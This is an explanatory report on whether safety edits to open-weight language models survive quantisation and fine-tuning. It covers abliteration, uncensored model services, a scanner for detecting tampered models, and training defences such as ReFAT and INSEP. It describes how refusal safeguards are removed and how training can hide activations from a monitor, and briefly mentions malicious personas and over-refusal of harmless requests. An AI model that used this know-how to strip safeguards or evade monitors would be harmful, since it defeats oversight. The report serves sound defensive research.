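Merging with a harmless adapter reduced the broad misalignment more than the narrow bad advice. In Qwen2.5-14B, when the harmless adapter had a 40% share, 10% of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of the harmful medical answers. Someone who tested the merged model only with general questions could miss much of the remaining harm. These experiments merged adapters, not whole models, and none of the adapters contained a directional correction, so the results can help decide what a test should cover but can't be used to predict how long an edit would last.

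### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each. A 4-bit version rounds each weight to one of 16 values and takes up about a quarter of the space, so it can run on a laptop. Hosts and hobbyists often make these versions themselves, and other people download them instead of the original.

Rounding can undo a small change to the weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the largest weight in a group is 200. A 4-bit version then has steps of 25, so all weights between −12.5 and 12.5 become 0. If unlearning had changed a weight from 3 to 9, the 4-bit version would store 0 in both cases. An 8-bit version has steps of about 1.56, so it would store about 3.1 before the change and 9.4 after it.

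Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their usefulness retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Results at 8 bits were close to those at full precision. Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery at 4 bits to the small weight changes these methods make. When they made larger changes to selected parts of the model, less of the knowledge returned, but some measures of usefulness fell.

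Later methods can avoid the problem. *KUDA* (2026) reports an unlearning method that mostly kept its effect when the model was quantized to 4 or 8 bits.

A projection along one direction also changes most weights only slightly, so rounding could erase a directional edit too. But rounding does not necessarily erase a small change that many weights share. If an edit lowers 100 weights by a twentieth of a step each, about five of them will cross a rounding boundary and fall by a whole step, so the total of all 100 falls by roughly the intended amount. Unlearning should have survived rounding for the same reason, and often it did not, so the question needs an experiment. Glass and colleagues did not quantise their edited models and list this as future work.

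Quantisation can also change refusal in an unedited model. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared quantised versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In seven of the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while a standard measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. The refusal direction kept a similarity above 0.97 to the original in every quantised model checked, so, as with fine-tuning, refusal can weaken even when the direction barely moves.

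Quantization can also make a model refuse more. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original, but also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. An edit that reduces false refusals could therefore lose some of its benefit when a host compresses the model, even if the rounding leaves the edit intact.

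Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have this effect. Random weight changes as large as the rounding errors moved compliance up or down, but the average change was close to zero. The real rounding errors, scaled to half their size, still reduced compliance by 5.8 points. Another 4-bit format, produced by the program llama.cpp, caused no clear shift in the same model. The number of bits alone therefore does not predict the result, so testing one 4-bit version cannot replace testing another.

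Run-time steering seems to tolerate quantisation better, provided the host recalculates the direction. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) extracted directions separately from the original and quantised versions of four models. The 8-bit directions had a similarity of at least 0.989 to the originals, and the 4-bit ones at least 0.945. Steering for positive or negative sentiment still worked in the three models where it was tested. At 8 bits, steering reduced accuracy in mathematics no more than it did in the original models, but the 4-bit results were inconclusive. Quantisation sometimes did far more damage than steering. Mistral-7B's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 54.5% to 36.5% at 4 bits before any steering. A host that copied the developer's published file would be applying the original model's direction to a quantised version, which Bhandari and Wade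 did not test.

### What downstream users should retest

A developer who releases an edited model can publish the acceptance test with it. Fine-tuners and hosts need the prompts, the grader's instructions, the exact edit strength, and the results for both the original and the edited model. Without the original model's results, they cannot calculate a preservation score or tell whether the unwanted behaviour has returned partially or completely.

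They should run the test on the final version they intend to serve, after all training, merging and quantisation. The order of these steps can change the result. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) found that whether factual edits survived better when made before or after compression depended on which 4-bit method was used. General ability scores poorly predicted whether the edits still worked.

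The developer's instructions should ask downstream users to:

- compare their version with the released one on the same prompts, for both the suppressed behaviour and refusal of harmful requests;
- add prompts from the field of any new training data, since harmful answers there can outlast broader misalignment;
- search that data for examples of the suppressed behaviour, including rare ones;
- test each quantised version separately, even when two use the same number of bits;
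- recalculate the direction and threshold of any run-time correction after changing the weights.

These tests need samples as large as the original acceptance test did. With only 100 requests, the 51% refusal rate of fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

If the behaviour has returned, repeating the original edit may not remove it. Glass and colleagues recommend run-time steering where the software supports it, because the user can extract a new direction from the fine-tuned model. Otherwise, the user can remove the opposing examples and retrain from the released version, or find a new direction in the fine-tuned model, edit it again and repeat the full acceptance test.

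## Deliberate reversal by people who hold the weights

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken an edit by accident, but someone who holds the weights can also try to undo it deliberately. Whether they do depends on what they would gain, which varies greatly between edits.

### Three routes back

The simplest way to reverse the edit is to use an earlier copy of the model. If the developer published the model before editing it, other people already have the unedited version, and anyone who finds a copy can download it to get the old behaviour. A developer can prevent this by making the edit before the first release. But many developers also publish the base model, which has not yet been trained as a chat assistant and so has learned little about refusing.

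*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* compared base and chat versions on 20 harmful requests. For Llama-3.2-3B, the base version complied 88% of the time and the chat version 30%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 75% and 57%. The study counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a standard refusal phrase near the start. Its compliance figures may therefore include useless replies, especially from base models, which tend to continue a text instead of answering it.

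Someone who holds the weights can also train the old behaviour back in. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes a team that stripped most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Another team needed about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had previously refused. Neither model lost much general ability. Training can restore a suppressed behaviour in the same way. Glass and colleagues saw refusal return even though very few of their training examples were refusals, and someone who wants a behaviour back can use as many examples as they like.

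The remaining route is to edit the model along the same direction with the opposite effect, strengthening a behaviour the developer weakened or weakening one the developer strengthened. A published direction does not always allow an exact reversal. Full projection removes the part of the original weights that lies along the direction, and that part cannot be recovered from the direction alone. Partial projection only shrinks it, so someone who knows the direction and the strength of the edit can calculate the original weights almost exactly. Exact recovery matters little in practice, because someone who wants a behaviour back needs only a model that shows it.

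No current open-weight model is known to withstand all such changes. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reported tests on 21 popular open-weight models, carried out with FAR.AI, a non-profit security research group. The researchers could tamper with all 21 despite their built-in safeguards. Newer models do not always resist better than older ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases after direction-based removal. The share of refusals the newer model kept ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older model's to 37 points higher.

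### Who gains from undoing an edit

Many users want a restriction removed, but probably few want a malicious persona back, though nobody seems to have measured the demand. A misaligned model gives bad advice to its own user, such as a plan for a bank robbery when the user asks how to make money. Even a criminal is better served by a model that follows instructions than by one with harmful aims of its own. A few people do have a use for such a model, including researchers who study misalignment and novelists who want a convincing villain, but the novelists don't need a model that is malicious in every conversation.

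There are two exceptions. First, someone might restore the persona to harm others, by publishing the altered model under a trustworthy name. Second, a persona edit can act as a restriction. Capping along the Assistant Axis, for example, made persona jailbreaks less effective. If a persona edit has the same effect, people who rely on those jailbreaks have a reason to undo it, even though they don't care about the persona.

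When an edit removes false refusals, the danger is that someone extends it to remove justified ones too. A user who wanted help with a stage prop has no reason to restore a refusal, and a cautious host, such as a school, can add its own instructions or filters. But someone seeking dangerous help also wants the model to answer more requests, and the edit has already moved it in that direction. How much more they would have to change depends on the model, because the share of justified refusals lost along with the false ones varied widely in tests by Joad and colleagues.

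Fixing false refusals may also reduce the demand for models without any safeguards. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. A model that judges requests more accurately might satisfy users like these. It would not satisfy people who want dangerous answers, so the edit is unlikely to eliminate the demand for models without safeguards.

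An edit that strengthens refusal of dangerous requests is the most likely to be reversed. It denies users something they have asked for, so the people it is meant to stop have a motive to remove it, and they can use all three routes. How much harm follows depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* uses the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. A small model with little capability in chemistry has a small gap, however readily it answers. The gap can grow with each more capable release, even if the safeguards are no easier to remove.

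### How many models have had their refusals removed

Removing a model's refusals by projecting out a direction is commonly called abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". Hugging Face, a website where people share open-weight models, listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on WXXI News. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium in Omaha, found that abliterated models outnumbered models whose safeguards people had removed by other methods.

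Sokhansanj had found even more repositories, 8,608, by September 2025. The two counts do not imply a decline, because his search covered every kind of safety modification. It also included words such as "unlock" and "role-play", so it picked up models that people had adapted for fiction or games.

Neither count measures how many people use these models. The same model can appear several times in different file formats, and more than half of the models Sokhansanj identified came in a format designed for ordinary computers. Someone who runs a model on a new cloud server may download it again each time, which raises Hugging Face's download count. The top 5% of suppliers accounted for more than 60% of downloads.

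The modifications work. In Sokhansanj's tests, unmodified models complied with 18.8% of unsafe requests, on subjects such as election disinformation and crime, while modified models complied with an average of 74.1%. Model size made little difference, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as modified models with 70 billion. Compliance does not measure the quality of the answers, however.

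Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to reversal. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that a laptop costing about $400 is now enough. Automated tools can do it in a few minutes.

Use of the modified models is mostly hidden, because they run on private computers and the original developers receive no record of the requests. NPR found scattered examples. Several accounts on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. The models also have legitimate uses. Police forces could simulate possible attacks, and security researchers can study malicious behaviour. These examples don't show whether legitimate or harmful use is more common.

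Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one of the automated tools, told NPR that AI models are information tools much like search engines, and that a handful of companies should not decide what is acceptable. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said that, unlike a search engine, some abliterated models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful encouragement. This could matter most for an isolated person whom nobody else is encouraging. Hunter's observation also suggests that a model without refusals is not simply neutral, since it keeps the eager manner of a chat assistant.

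### Models without refusals as a paid service

Users no longer need to hold the weights themselves. Abliteration, a company founded in Palo Alto in 2025, sells access to modified open-weight models through a web page and a programming interface. At the end of August 2026 it launched a model based on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had released the month before. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models still will not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

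Abliteration.ai defends its service as a tool for security testing, because defenders have to reproduce an attack before they can prepare for it and ordinary models often refuse to help. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, the company's co-founder, Devon, wants defenders to be able to imitate bad actors and so move as quickly as possible. Some security firms value such models for simulated attacks, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones.

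Removing refusals does not necessarily make a model much better at security work. Young cites an experiment in which this raised a model's score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50, while the rate of unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47. The gain might be larger for a more capable model that refuses more of the work it could do, so a tester should measure the gain on the actual task.

Critics focus on who else can use the service. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to sociopaths and expects people to use them for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Security testing is a reason to give defenders such a model, but it justifies an open service only if the provider can tell defenders from attackers. When the August model came out,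 the company had no robust identity checks and offered a moderation layer for customers to set up themselves.

The company has since launched a cheaper version. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, reported that the launch came in October, in the same week that researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. It could have been useful both to defenders hurrying to test and repair their sites and to attackers trying to break in.

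The provider of a hosted model can see requests, refuse customers and shut down accounts to limit misuse, none of which is possible once a model runs on a private computer. Hosting also gives people without suitable hardware access to larger models, so its advantage over a download depends on the provider using those powers.

### Does publishing a direction help attackers?

Some people object that a paper describing the direction behind refusal shows adversaries how to remove refusal. Arditi and colleagues replied that they did not think their refusal study introduced new risks, because it was already well known that fine-tuning could cheaply remove safeguards.

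The map argument is weak if it concerns the direction for a particular model. Finding a refusal direction takes little compute, and anyone who wants to use it on an open-weight model already has the weights needed to calculate it, so keeping it secret would give the developer little protection. An attacker may not even need a direction. Young describes a newer approach that does not use directions, and the fine-tuning results above did not depend on knowing one.

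A published direction would help an adversary more if it had taken months to find. OpenAI's search for the toxic persona feature depended on a very large sparse autoencoder, and a published result would spare others that work. But few people want the persona, and simpler methods can find a direction for it. Publication would help developers and hosts who want to remove the behaviour more than it would help people who want to restore it.

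The objection is stronger when it concerns the method. Abliterated models were rare in 2024, but two years later there were thousands, and they had overtaken models modified by other means. If the older methods had been just as convenient, people would have had little reason to switch. Arditi and colleagues are right in their reply about money, since altering a 70-billion-parameter model already cost only $200, but they leave out skill and effort. Fine-tuning requires suitable training examples and someone who knows how to run the training, while the newer tools require neither.

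Publication did not necessarily cause the growth in the number of modified models. Over the same period, open-weight models became more capable, software for running them at home improved, and programmers automated the removal of refusals. Some people who abliterated a model would otherwise have removed its refusals by fine-tuning. The effect of publication cannot be measured by counting repositories, because the count does not show how many modified models would exist without it.

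The evidence therefore suggests that publishing the method made removal more convenient, and that publishing a refusal direction for one more model would now add very little. Withholding that direction would also prevent outside researchers from checking the developer's correction and hosts from applying it at run time. Publishing a ready-made tool would add more, because it saves users the work that still limits who can remove a safeguard.

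### Detecting a modified model

A keyword search finds only models whose publishers advertise the change. A company that downloads a model from an unfamiliar source may want to know whether someone has altered it without saying so. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, published in August 2026, tests a scanner that checks a model's activations for signs of alteration.

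The scanner runs 16 pairs of harmful and harmless requests through the model and calculates the direction between the two groups by a difference in means. It then measures how far apart the groups lie along that direction:

separation = (average reading on harmful requests − average reading on harmless requests) / typical spread within a group.

A model passes if its separation is above 3.5, while a separation below 2 suggests that it has no safety training. If a genuine copy of the original is available, the scanner also compares the two models' directions. It raises an alarm if their similarity is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%.

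The study covered 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and found four kinds of modification. The last column of the table gives the share of 20 harmful requests that the modified models complied with.

| Modification | Separation after it | Direction compared with the original | Caught by | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training missing or removed | 0.5 to 1.4 | Absent or very different | Both checks | 75–95% |
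| Abliterated Llama-3.1-8B | 3.33, down from 5.67 | Similarity as low as 0.30 | Both checks | 93% |
| Abliterated Gemma 2 9B | 4.54, down from 4.66 | Similarity as low as 0.70 | Comparison with the original only | 100% |
| "Uncensored" fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B | 5.45, down from 5.67 | Essentially unchanged | Neither check | 97% |

The scanner could not detect the fine-tuned Llama in the last row. The model's activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost as clearly as the original's did, but it answered nearly all of the harmful ones. Looking at other layers did not help, because the separation stayed above 4 at every layer the study examined. The model's publisher has not documented the training, so the cause is uncertain. The training may have changed only how the last part of the model turns its activations into words, which would fit the earlier evidence that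 models represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse.

The separation check alone classified 10 of the 14 models correctly when the study set the thresholds without using the model being tested. Two of the four errors are debatable. The scanner rated Mistral-7B-Instruct as lacking safety training, contrary to its label, but the model complied with 95% of the harmful requests. The scanner also gave the abliterated Llama a more severe rating than the study's label did. The other two errors, on the abliterated Gemma and the "uncensored" Llama, were real misses.

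Fourteen models are too few to estimate how the scanner would perform on the thousands of modified models online. The measurements are also imprecise. The study measured three safety concepts in each model, and for 26 of the 42 measurements the margin of error included the pass mark of 3.5. Compliance tended to be higher in models with smaller separation, with a correlation of −0.55, but the rank correlation was not statistically significant.

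The scanner is faster than a standard behavioural test, taking 10 to 40 seconds per model compared with the study's estimate of 30 to 60 minutes. Compression also seems to affect it little. In an earlier round of tests, storing Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits changed the separation by at most 4.4%. A host could therefore use the scanner to reject obvious cases quickly, then run a behavioural test on every model that passes the scan.

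Detection doesn't help against people who remove safeguards for their own use, because they already know the model is altered. It matters most when someone passes an altered model to people who don't want one, which is also the main reason anyone would restore a malicious persona. But the scanner covers only harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and refusal. The study did not test it on a misaligned persona, and a model with such a persona can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

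## Training a model so that its safeguards are harder to remove

Before release, a developer can change how a model learns its safeguards, in case someone deliberately tries to remove them. Most research on this concerns refusal of harmful requests, the safeguard that abliteration removes.

### Why a safeguard on one direction is fragile

Abliteration works if someone can find the refusal direction from examples and the model depends on that direction to refuse. Models with ordinary safety training tend to meet both conditions. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspect that this is because models learn short, formulaic refusals. Llama 2, for example, uses almost the same words to decline requests about shoplifting, hacking public Wi-Fi and stealing cryptocurrency. Such uniform answers may concentrate the refusal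 signal in one direction.

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever its total evidence of harm is above 4 units, and a harmful request produces 6. If all 6 come from one direction, removing that direction leaves none, and the model complies. If they come equally from four directions, removing one leaves 4.5, and the model still refuses. Real models don't combine evidence this neatly, but several defences are meant to create this kind of redundancy.

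### Training while the direction is suppressed

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes ReFAT, a method that trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when its refusal direction is removed. ReFAT finds this direction by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It then removes the direction from the activations on some of the harmful requests while training the model to refuse them, so the model has to learn other signs that a request is harmful. Training shifts the activations, so ReFAT recalculates the direction every four steps. The direction is not removed when the finished model is used.

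The training data contained 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 ordinary conversations and, to limit false refusals, 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers then removed the refusal direction from the models and tested them on 400 harmful requests.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | MMLU score | Harmless but suspicious-sounding requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% → 10.4% | 65.9 → 65.2 | 97.2% → 97.6% |
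| Mistral-7B | 85.6% → 21.1% | 58.9 → 58.2 | 92.4% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% → 18.8% | 52.0 → 52.4 | 89.2% → 88.7% |

Ordinary refusal training on the same data left success rates of 50.8%, 70.0% and 44.2%. Suppressing the direction during training therefore accounts for most of the improvement in Llama and Mistral, and about a third in Gemma. The suppression does not seem to cause Mistral's extra false refusals, because ordinary refusal training produced the same number.

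ReFAT also made the models harder to jailbreak. Yu and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks shift activations away from the refusal direction, much as removing the direction does. In attacks where another language model repeatedly rewrote harmful requests to get past Llama-3-8B's safeguards, ReFAT reduced the success rate from 29.9% to 11.5%. The researchers did not test attacks that fine-tune the model.

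A later comparison found much less benefit. In *INSEP*, a JPMorgan Chase study, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen2.5-7B with ReFAT's published default settings. After they removed the refusal direction, the model's harm score was 0.734, compared with 0.801 without ReFAT. This score measures how far the model complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is not directly comparable with the success rates above. The comparison also used a new model and let the simulated attacker choose the most effective layer. The researchers were testing a competing method of their own, which ranked first. Even so, their result is a good reason for developers to test ReFAT on the model they plan to release.

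A method like the preventative steering described earlier could apply the same idea to a malicious persona. The ReFAT experiments tested only refusal, so they don't show whether this would work.

### Longer, reasoned refusals

Abu Shairah and colleagues tried to spread the refusal signal by changing the content of the refusals. They had GPT-4o write 4,289 refusals, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, a clear statement of refusal and an ethical reason for it. They combined these with 5,711 ordinary answers and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. They then attacked each trained model by calculating a new refusal direction and projecting it out of the weights.

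| Model | Refusals before and after abliteration, original model | Refusals before and after abliteration, trained on longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The training itself lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Abliteration then damaged the retrained models more than it damaged the originals. The retrained Llama's score fell from 46.4 to 41.8, and about 11% of its answers became incoherent. An attacker would therefore get a model that performed worse and still refused.

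The judge classified answers only as safe or unsafe, so some of the surviving "refusals" may have been evasive or confused. The main comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of refusal length, because the original models did not receive the same amount of extra training on short refusals. The researchers did not report how often the models refused harmless requests, or test the models against fine-tuning.

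### Strengthening the direction

Rank-one safety injection, which Shairah and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the single refusal direction and strengthens it, using the same kind of weight edit that Glass and colleagues used to make answers shorter. "Rank-one" refers to the matrix ddᵀ in that edit. At a strength of 0.5, the edit raises the component of a matrix's output along the refusal direction from 2 to 3. The edit needs no further training and suits a model that complies too readily with harmful requests.

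Strengthening the refusal direction is much less promising as protection against abliteration, because the added refusal still depends on that direction, and fully projecting it out removes the component however large it is. Too large an increase could also make the model refuse harmless requests, as adding the direction did in the 2024 refusal study. How long the edit would survive fine-tuning probably depends on the model, as it did for the brevity edit.

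### Making the direction hard to estimate

INSEP, the method that Brugere and colleagues developed, targets the measurement on which abliteration depends. During training, it reduces the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction:

separability = (average reading on harmful requests − average reading on harmless requests)² / (variance of harmful readings + variance of harmless readings).

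If the averages are 6 and 2 and each variance is 1, the separability is (6 − 2)²/(1 + 1) = 8. If training moves the averages to 4.5 and 3.5, the separability falls to 1/2, and the difference in means contains much less information about refusal. To keep the model's behaviour unchanged, INSEP also trains it to reproduce its original refusals of harmful requests and its original answers to harmless ones.

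When the direction was removed from Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score was 0.801 without INSEP and 0.052 with it. The most successful of the study's five attacks scored 0.171, compared with 0.847 on the undefended model. MMLU accuracy barely changed, and false refusals rose from 5.1% to 6.4%.

Brugere and colleagues tested seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each defence by multiplying safety by measures of answer quality and retained knowledge. INSEP averaged 0.799, compared with 0.563 for the next-best defence and 0.469 for the undefended models. The simulated attackers mostly drew their examples from the same public datasets as INSEP's training, which may have favoured INSEP. The researchers do not claim that it resists every attacker.

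Harm scores alone can be misleading, because a model can have a low score without being useful. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to withstand harmful changes to its activations, gave Llama-3.2-1B a harm score of only 0.003, but the model refused 86% of harmless requests. With another defence, AMRA, Gemma-2-2B had a harm score of 0.007, but only 17% of its answers addressed the question.

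### Building safety into the original training

Instead of relying on refusal training at the end, a developer can change the text from which the model first learns language. An October 2025 study by Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, compared six versions of SmolLM2-1.7B from an earlier project called Safety Pretraining. The versions were the same size but differed in their training data:

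- the raw text;
- only text that classifiers rated safe;
- safe text plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary material;
- the safe and rewritten text with tags marking harmful content;
- the safe and rewritten text with example refusals;
- all of these safety measures together.

The researchers tested each version of the model on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, before and after removing a refusal direction at run time. The version with all the safety measures changed least and still refused most harmful prompts. Adding tags or example refusals to the rewritten text also helped. The version with rewritten text alone refused the most harmful prompts before the removal but complied with many of them afterwards. A developer who tested the versions only before the removal might therefore have chosen that one.

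False refusals stayed low throughout, but the comparison did not measure general ability or include fine-tuning attacks. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that refusal training alone is fragile, but none of the six versions added only refusals. The closest was the ordinary SmolLM2 chat model, which lost many of its refusals.

The attack in this study may have been weak, since it removed none of Qwen3-14B's refusals, whereas a different edit by Glass and colleagues had removed most of them. The study also used only 50 harmful prompts per version, so a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The results support combining several safety measures, but they don't show that the combination would withstand a stronger edit.

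### Attackers who fine-tune

A defence against abliteration may offer no protection against fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues tested both attacks on Llama-3.2-1B, using only 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning. The table gives harm scores, where lower is safer.

| Defence | What its training does | After the strongest abliteration attack | After harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing added | 0.832 | 0.727 |
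| INSEP | Makes harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction | 0.146 | 0.717 |
| ART | Teaches refusal with the direction removed, as ReFAT does | 0.049 | 0.762 |
| Representation rerouting | Redirects representations of harmful content | 0.286 | 0.705 |
| AMRA | Replaces the refusal signal with random substitutes | 0.527 | 0.716 |
| ReFAT | Teaches refusal with the direction removed | 0.637 | 0.769 |
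| Booster | Prepares the model for harmful fine-tuning | 0.701 | 0.759 |
| LAT | Trains against harmful changes to activations | 0.004, by refusing everything | 0.790 |

After fine-tuning, every defended model was within 0.07 of the undefended one, and four were more harmful than it. Booster gave no protection, although its developers designed it for this threat. This test covers one small model, but larger models failed in similar ways on the main 2026 benchmark of tamper resistance.

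That benchmark is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which also produced the University of Waterloo tests mentioned earlier. It applied nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning, to 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B with published defences, including ReFAT. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. This limit matters because a badly damaged model may comply with a request without giving useful help. Without the limit, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%.

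Every model had a worst-case harm score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In smaller trials with one or two attacks, larger models did no better, and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93.

The best of the five defended versions used TAR, which simulates tampering during training. TAR lowered Llama-3-8B's worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18% before any tampering, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but accuracy was still only 24% when a more lenient grader accepted these.

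Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. One of these defences, Booster, reduced the harm score in Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned its settings. Such a defence could be useful against accidental damage from a few bad examples, though it fails against someone determined to remove the safeguard.

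Developers' claims about tamper resistance need independent testing. A 2026 review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, notes that papers often report resistance to thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred. The review also says that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contain no tampering tests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing a model's worst-case capabilities after harmful fine-tuning as a necessary step before release.

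### Removing a tendency or a capability

A model that refuses to explain a dangerous process may still know how it works, so someone who removes the refusal can get that knowledge. This is not possible if the model never learned the process. TamperBench calls this kind of protection ignorance-based and does not test it in its experiments.

The most direct way to make safeguards harder to remove is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data. O'Brien and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as a way to make safeguards resistant to tampering, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists careful selection of training data as a priority for open-weight models. Developers have to decide what to leave out before the most expensive stage of training. Leaving it out also affects legitimate users, since a biologist may need some of the same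 knowledge as someone planning harm.

Trying to remove knowledge after training is less reliable. Some unlearned knowledge returned after 4-bit quantisation. Quantisation rounds the weights, which adds no facts, so that knowledge must still have been in the model.

Leaving knowledge out is not permanent protection either, because an attacker can teach it to the model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) measures resistance by the number of training steps an attacker needs:

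resistance = the first step at which the model's expected average error on the attacker's data is at or below a chosen limit.

If an attacker has to train a model for 400 steps before its error on the relevant material falls to the limit, the model's resistance to that attack is 400. Two models that both lack the material can have very different resistance. A model with strong general knowledge of the field may learn the missing part quickly, just as someone who knows Danish and Swedish can learn Norwegian faster than someone who knows only Japanese. A developer therefore has to test how fast the model learns the material, as well as whether it knows it at release.

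It is difficult to remove a model's ability to adopt a malicious persona. Vetter and colleagues traced several persona features to villain stories and other common kinds of writing, so excluding all the relevant text from the training data would also limit the model's ability to write fiction or recognise manipulation. An edit that weakens the persona mainly makes the model adopt it less often, and someone with the weights could restore it.

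### A robust safeguard or a simple control

A developer can easily control false refusals by adjusting a single direction. If training has made refusal independent of that direction, adjusting it will have less effect.

Training on longer refusals may also make it more damaging to adjust a model's refusal behaviour later. Abu Shairah and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction from models trained this way harmed their general abilities more, and concluded that refusal had become more entangled with the rest of the model. A developer trying to reduce false refusals could cause the same damage.

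In Abu Shairah and colleagues' retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the refusal direction no longer stopped the refusals, but a monitor could probably still distinguish harmful from harmless requests by their activations. Before the direction was removed, the distance between the two groups was 75.0, compared with 76.3 in the original model. Removing it reduced the distance by only 13%, compared with 38% in the original.

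INSEP conflicts more directly with monitoring because it deliberately weakens the signal that a simple monitor would use. In the example above, training reduces the distance between the two groups along the refusal direction from 4 standard deviations to 1. By its thresholds, the scanner described in the previous section would pass a model at 4 but not at 1, so it could reject a well-protected model. Neither study tested this combination. Brugere and colleagues also point to evidence that training can hide activations from a monitor without changing the model's behaviour. A host therefore can't judge a model's safety or the strength of its safeguard from this signal alone.

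The developer can reduce the conflict by correcting false refusals first, while the direction can still be used to adjust them. The developer then strengthens the safeguards and repeats the acceptance test. Keeping a private copy of the model from before this step makes later adjustments easier. Hosts and fine-tuners receive only the strengthened version, so they may have to correct its remaining false refusals with instructions or more training.

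## What open-weight and closed developers can each do with a direction

The defences in the previous section have to be in place before release, but some faults are discovered only afterwards. Suppose a developer releases a chat model and learns a week later that long conversations sometimes bring out a harmful persona. Its researchers find a direction for the persona, and reducing the activations' component along that direction stops the behaviour and passes every check in the acceptance test. The developer's options for using this fix depend on who holds the weights.

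### The same fault in three settings

The developer of a closed model can add a run-time correction to the software on its own servers, edit the weights, retrain the model or take it offline. Any of these changes reaches every user once the developer makes it on the servers. A run-time correction could go live within hours of passing its tests, while retraining takes longer and requires a new round of testing. Users can only compare the model's answers before and after the change.

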